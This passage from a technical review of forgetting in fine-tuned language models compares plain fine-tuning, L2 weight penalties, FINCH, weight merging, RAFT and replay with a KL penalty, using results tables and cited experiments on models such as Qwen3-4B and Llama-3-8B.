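| Model and new task | Plain fine-tuning | L2 penalty | FINCH |
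|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, author facts | 83.5 / −9.6 | 83.5 / −5.4 | 83.3 / +0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, chemistry | 62.5 / −10.9 | 57.5 / −11.0 | 65.0 / −1.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, Galician | 89.0 / −14.3 | 92.0 / −18.6 | 90.0 / −2.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, author facts | 83.3 / −9.0 | 82.8 / −6.4 | 84.3 / −1.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, chemistry | 55.8 / −9.6 | 60.8 / −9.3 | 56.7 / +1.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, Galician | 97.0 / −8.5 | 97.0 / −8.7 | 98.5 / −0.5 |

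The L2 penalty reduced forgetting on the author facts but made little difference or did harm elsewhere. Across all six cases, scores on the general benchmarks fell by an average of 10.3 points with plain fine-tuning, 9.9 with the penalty and 0.7 with FINCH. But Prashant and colleagues fixed the penalty's strength at 0.001 and tuned only the learning rate and batch size, so the penalty may have been too weak, as it probably was in some of the ImageNet comparisons.

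The theory behind FINCH is itself based on weight movement. For plain gradient descent, it bounds the forgetting in each step by roughly a constant times the step's length, then bounds that length using the training loss. This guarantees that short steps cause little forgetting, but doesn't imply that long steps cause much. The argument applies only loosely to AdamW, the optimizer used in the experiments, because AdamW's step size depends much less on the size of the gradient.

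WiSE-FT, with equal weight on the pretrained and fine-tuned models, did worse than plain fine-tuning in their tests, with an average fall of 12.6 points. They selected settings by accuracy on the new task, which may have favoured runs whose weights moved further before averaging. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, also found that merging language models' weights did not reliably reduce forgetting.

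Harmon and colleagues counted the questions that a model answered correctly before training but not after, and corrected for lucky guesses. Average scores can hide these losses, because a model that forgets ten answers and learns ten others gets the same score.

### RAFT's smaller weight distance

Some researchers still treat a smaller weight distance as a sign of less forgetting. In *RAFT*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) rewrote training answers in a style closer to the model's own. They then trained the model on these answers while also training it to match the original model's predictions on text the fine-tuned model generated. For SmolLM3-3B, the average relative weight distance was 12.6% smaller with RAFT than with plain fine-tuning (0.0458 versus 0.0524). The researchers suggest the smaller distance means that fine-tuning overwrote less pretrained knowledge.

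RAFT preserved general performance better than plain fine-tuning. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, SmolLM3-3B averaged 31.2% before training, 31.4% after RAFT and 24.9% after plain fine-tuning. But comparing two methods on one model cannot show that weight distance predicts forgetting. RAFT changes the training answers and adds an output penalty, and either could reduce both forgetting and weight movement. Li, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that distance is not the only factor and criticise L2-SP for ignoring the model's behaviour.

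### Replay

Replay limits forgetting by including old data in fine-tuning. The developers of most language models do not release their pretraining data, but a language model can generate a substitute. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) generated text from the original model by prompting it with only the start-of-document marker. During fine-tuning, they added a penalty on the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' predictions on this text.

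In one experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was fine-tuned to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge, and it worked as well on text the model had generated itself as on text from another model's pretraining data. Ordinary next-token training on the other model's data increased forgetting, probably because Llama had to learn a new distribution of text.

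This penalty uses the same kind of measure that blocked learning in the Korean experiment, but applies it to text that resembles the old data, so the model is free to change its predictions on the new task. Replay also doesn't limit how far the weights move. Marek and colleagues found that replay allowed high learning rates, which normally cause more forgetting, so the model reached the target loss sooner. In a separate test with a 205-million-parameter model, LoRA learned less than plain fine-tuning and forgot more.

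Replay cannot prevent forgetting when a model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million parameters on English and Spanish text, using 17,000 tokens per parameter. When they fine-tuned it on Spanish, it could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A version trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English.

Replay also takes more computation than a weight penalty. With equal batches of new and replayed text, plus a forward pass through the original model, each step takes a little over twice as much computation as usual. Smaller amounts of replay can still help. In Han and colleagues' Korean experiment with Qwen, using old data for 1% of the training text removed 28% of forgetting, about as much as the L2 penalty at a strength of 30. Combining that replay with the larger ε for the output embeddings removed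 80%.
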